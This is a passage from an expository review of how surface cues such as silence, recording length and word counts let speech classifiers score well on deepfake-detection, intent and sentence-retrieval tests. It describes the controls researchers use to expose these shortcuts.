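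The organisers also computed a surface baseline, using the share of frames without speech as the detection score. The deepfake task combined the 2019 data with recordings from the 2018 and 2020 voice conversion challenges. The table compares the baseline with the best submitted system. The baseline's errors cover only uncompressed recordings, while the system's also cover compressed ones.

| Genuine recordings from | Fakes from | Error, share of non-speech alone | Error, best system |
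|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | ASVspoof 2019 | 25.0% | 0.3% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | both voice conversion challenges | 9.2% | 0.6% |
| 2018 challenge | all sources | 44.2% | 23.4% |
| 2020 challenge | all sources | 51.1% | 17.0% |
| all sources | all sources | 37.6% | 15.6% |

Like the baseline, the system did well where the genuine recordings came from the 2019 data and much worse elsewhere. The share of non-speech could separate genuine 2019 recordings from genuine 2018 recordings with an error of 11.9%. A detector that had learned to expect the amount of silence in the 2019 data would therefore reject many genuine recordings from other sources. The organisers think this is at least part of what happened.

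However, the databases also differ in speakers and recording conditions, and the baseline's errors do not match the system's in detail. The baseline did worse on the 2020 recordings than on the 2018 ones, while the system did better. Silence probably explains some of the gap, but the table doesn't show how much.

#### ASVspoof 5 and current detectors

Length again helped distinguish genuine recordings from fakes in the training data of ASVspoof 5, the 2024 edition. Martín-Doñas, Roselló and colleagues (2024) report in *ASASVIcomtech* that the durations of genuine recordings were spread fairly evenly between 10 and 20 seconds, while those of the fakes clustered around 11 seconds. If the fakes' durations followed a bell curve, the reported averages would imply that a threshold of about 13 seconds misclassifies roughly 30% of each group. Silence at the start was rare, but it occurred only in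 genuine recordings and two of the eight kinds of fake.

To prevent one of their detectors from using these differences, Martín-Doñas and colleagues gave it exactly six seconds of each recording, taken from a random position during training and from the middle during testing. For another detector, they trimmed the silence at both ends of each recording.

The organisers had taken similar precautions with the development and test data. They cut the silence at each end at a random point, then kept a piece of random length between 4 and 10 seconds. This gave genuine and faked recordings nearly the same distribution of durations. The organisers left the training data unchanged, so a detector could still learn the length difference, but it wouldn't help in the test.

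Some later studies reuse the hidden recordings from 2021. *Assessing the Impact of Speaker Identity in Speech Spoofing Detection* (2026) uses them to test detectors trained on ASVspoof 5, because detectors can't exploit non-speech in these recordings. Other studies still use the 2019 data, where the shortcut remains. In *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, Elabid and Arar (2026) measured the shortcut's effect on WavLM, a self-supervised speech model similar to HuBERT. They left the model unchanged and trained a small classifier on the mean and standard deviation of its frame vectors. They tested the classifier on the 2019 data and on In-the-Wild, a collection of genuine and faked recordings of public figures.

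The table gives the equal error rates for the fourth of WavLM's twelve layers, with all four combinations of original and trimmed recordings.

| Training recordings | Test recordings | ASVspoof 2019 | In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | original | 1.5% | 18.3% |
| original | trimmed | 7.8% | 17.6% |
| trimmed | original | 5.4% | 16.9% |
| trimmed | trimmed | 6.0% | 15.1% |

On the 2019 data, trimming only the test recordings raised the error by 6.3 percentage points. Part of this increase could have occurred because the classifier had not been trained on trimmed recordings. When the training recordings were trimmed too, the error was still 4.5 points higher than with the original recordings.

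Elabid and Arar also trained a classifier on silence durations alone. Its error on the 2019 data was 18.8% or 23.4%, depending on how quiet a frame had to be to count as silence. The classifier with access to WavLM had an error 17 points below the lower of these figures, but its error was five times as high when the test recordings had no silence. A large margin over a surface baseline therefore shows that a model also uses other information, but not that it ignores the surface property.

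On In-the-Wild, the silence classifier did no better than guessing, with errors between 49% and 58%. An error above 50% means the cue points the wrong way. In the 2019 test data, the median silence at the start is 0.77 seconds for genuine recordings and 0.05 seconds for fakes, but on In-the-Wild it is zero for genuine recordings and 0.24 seconds for fakes. Training and testing on trimmed recordings lowered WavLM's error on In-the-Wild. For the fourth layer, the improvement was within the uncertainty due to the choice of speakers, but it exceeded that uncertainty in 11 of the 24 combinations of layer and averaging method.

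Silence also affected which layers looked best. Trimming silence from both sets of recordings raised the first layer's error on the 2019 data from 3.2% to 16.0%, a far larger increase than in the fourth layer. Comparisons of layers in word tests could similarly depend on duration if some layers preserve it better than others.

Elabid and Arar also checked whether zero padding could reveal length. Padding changed WavLM's vectors even for the frames that contained speech, because the model normalises its input over the whole padded recording. But a classifier given only the amount of padding had an error between 41.6% and 48.9%, so padding was a weak cue in these data.

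### Tests of meaning that a list of words can solve

The same kind of audit can be done for surface properties other than length. In intent classification, a program takes a spoken command and determines what the speaker wants, such as switching on a light. Fluent Speech Commands, a common test set, has about 30,000 recordings with 31 intents. Classifiers that use unchanged self-supervised models score above 99% on it, which might suggest that the models represent what the commands mean.

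Choi, Pasad and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Speech Representations are More Phonetic than Semantic*, replaced each command with a list of how often each word occurs in it. The lists for "red sea" and "blue sea is blue" have only the word "sea" in common. They don't record sound, word order, or that "red" is closer in meaning to "blue" than to "sea". A decision tree, a classifier that applies a series of yes-or-no tests to these counts, still classified 100% of the test commands correctly. It also scored 100% when none of the test speakers appeared in the training data.

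The baseline scores 100%, so no model can beat it, and these two versions of the test can't provide evidence that a model represents meaning. Choi and colleagues also used a harder version, in which training and test commands share as few word sequences as possible, and a smaller test set, Snips Smartlights, with 1,660 recordings and six intents. Across all these tests, the word counts did about as well as the speech models or better in almost every case.

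The models' high scores are still evidence that they distinguish words, because a speech model has to recover the words from the sound, whereas the decision tree received the correct words. The result does not show that the models lack information about meaning. Word identity is a surface property here only because the test is supposed to measure meaning, unlike the same-different task, which is supposed to measure word identity.

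Choi and colleagues looked for meaning more directly by comparing the cosine similarities of near-homophones, such as "dog" and "dig", with those of words related in meaning, such as "dog" and "puppy". In every model and layer they examined, near-homophones were closer together than synonyms, although synonyms were closer than random pairs. They subtracted the average similarity of random pairs because raw similarities could be close to 1 even for unrelated words. If Huo and Dunbar's objection to cosine distances is right, the models may represent more meaning than this comparison shows.

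Word length could contribute to this result too. Choi and colleagues counted two words as near-homophones if their edit distance was at most 0.4 times the phoneme count of the longer word, so the shorter word must have at least 60% as many phonemes as the longer one. Synonyms have no such limit, so a model that represented length would tend to place near-homophones closer together than synonyms even if it represented no phonemes. The study describes no control for this. Length is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since many random pairs also have similar lengths. Comparing near-homophones with synonyms and random pairs matched for difference in phoneme count would show how much of the result remains.

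### Sentence retrieval with one voice or several

Krahn and Fosler-Lussier (2026), in *What Do Multilingual Self-Supervised Speech Encoders Know About Sentence Meaning?*, also tested for meaning, but across languages. They averaged a model's frame vectors over a spoken sentence and trained a linear probe to turn the average into the text embedding of the English translation. They then gave the probe new recordings and checked how often the English sentence nearest to its output was the correct translation.

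One set of recordings, FLEURS, contains Wikipedia sentences read by several speakers, and the test speakers are not in the training data. The other contains New Testament recordings with one speaker per language. As a baseline, Krahn and Fosler-Lussier used a version of WavLM trained only on English speech. XEUS, one of the multilingual models, was trained on more than 4,000 languages. The scores are averages over non-English languages, each with its own probe.

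| Recordings | XEUS | English-only WavLM | Margin | Baseline errors avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLEURS | 33% | 13% | 20 points | 23% |
| New Testament | 60% | 48% | 12 points | 23% |

XEUS scored almost twice as high on the New Testament, but the English-only model's score rose by even more, so XEUS's margin over it fell from 20 to 12 points. As a share of the English-only model's errors, the margin stayed the same. Neither measure supports the conclusion that XEUS represents the meaning of the New Testament sentences better.

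Krahn and Fosler-Lussier think recordings by one speaker let the probe use features of the voice and the recording channel. The voice alone can't identify a verse, since every verse in a language has the same speaker. But the speaker says a given word much the same way each time, so the probe can learn which sounds go with which English words without a representation that works across voices. Subtracting each language's average embedding would remove a constant effect of the voice, but it did not bring the New Testament results for languages unseen in training up to the level of the separate probes.

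The two sets also differ in other ways. The probes had 4,000 verses per language to learn from in the New Testament, compared with at most 1,509 different sentences in FLEURS. The New Testament covers a narrower range of topics, and only 12 languages occur in both sets. But the New Testament test had about 1,400 candidates instead of 350, which should have made it harder. Recording the same sentences with one speaker and with several would isolate the effect of the voice.

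Names are another possible shortcut, because many sound similar in different languages. A probe could find a sentence about Warsaw by detecting only the name. Krahn and Fosler-Lussier therefore had a language model replace the names in the English sentences with descriptions such as "the place". They tested each language with a probe trained only on the others, using the FLEURS sentences that contained names.

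After the replacement, the two strongest models, w2v-BERT 2.0 and the largest OmniASR model, still found the right sentence in 33% and 31% of cases, compared with 6% for the English-only WavLM. Weaker models scored between 7% and 14%, leaving them little or no advantage over WavLM. When Krahn and Fosler-Lussier instead kept only the names, scores were well below those for complete sentences, so names help but can't account for the strongest models' results.

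The study's main text describes no control for sentence duration. Translations of a long sentence tend to be long too, so a probe could use duration to rule out candidates. If it could sort the 350 FLEURS sentences into ten equal groups by duration, a guess within the right group would be correct 1 time in 35 (2.9%), compared with 0.3% without duration. Duration alone is therefore unlikely to explain a score of 33%, but it could account for a noticeable part of a score of 6%. Comparing models with WavLM removes this contribution only if their averaged vectors contain about as much information about duration as WavLM's do. Ranking the English sentences by how well their length fits the recording's duration would measure the contribution directly.

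### When duration is a legitimate cue

Duration also carries linguistic information. In Finnish, "tuli" (fire) and "tuuli" (wind) differ mainly in vowel length. In English, stress tends to lengthen a syllable, which helps distinguish the noun "record" from the verb. Networks that detect pitch accents, like those of Stehwien and colleagues, can therefore benefit from encoding duration, and a model that ignored it entirely would represent speech less well.

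Using duration is a fault only if the test is meant to measure something else, or if the duration difference would disappear where people want to use the model. "Category" will usually last longer than "cat" in a radio broadcast, just as it does in a test set, so a keyword search program may as well use the difference. But the program's score on that test set would be misleading as evidence that it represents phonemes.

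The ASVspoof challenge was supposed to measure whether a program recognises faked speech, but the genuine and faked recordings in its data differ in how much silence they contain. A program can use this difference to tell them apart, even though anyone producing a fake can add or remove silence. Müller and colleagues object only to the difference in duration and recommend distributing silence evenly between genuine and faked recordings. They regard the content of silence as a legitimate cue, since a synthesis system is unlikely to reproduce faint background noise perfectly. *ASVspoof 2021* makes the same distinction between the content of non-speech and its length.

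For spoken words, it is harder to separate the shortcut from the property being tested, because duration and phonemes change together. Giving "tuli" and "tuuli" the same total duration would still leave the vowel a larger share of "tuuli", but it would remove part of a difference that listeners use. A baseline that uses only total duration has no information about which sound was long, so a model that compares the vowel with the rest of the word can still outperform it. A test of sensitivity to vowel length should also vary speaking rate, so that total duration no longer indicates the right word.

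In medical uses, the same measurement can reflect a symptom or the way the data was collected. Slow speech and long pauses can be signs of dementia, so a program that detects the disease from speech can legitimately use them. But if a clinic lets patients talk for longer than healthy volunteers, or starts their recordings earlier, the length of the file also indicates which group a speaker belongs to. A duration baseline would score well in either case. To tell the two cases apart, a tester could measure pauses within the speech separately from file length, and repeat the test with recordings from a clinic that follows a different procedure.

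Even a legitimate cue can work badly for some speakers. A model that uses recording length to predict word length may do well on average but make more mistakes with people who speak slowly, whose "cat" lasts as long as other people's "category". An average score or margin can hide this. Reporting the model's score and the duration baseline separately for slow, medium and fast speakers would reveal it, provided the groups say the same words.
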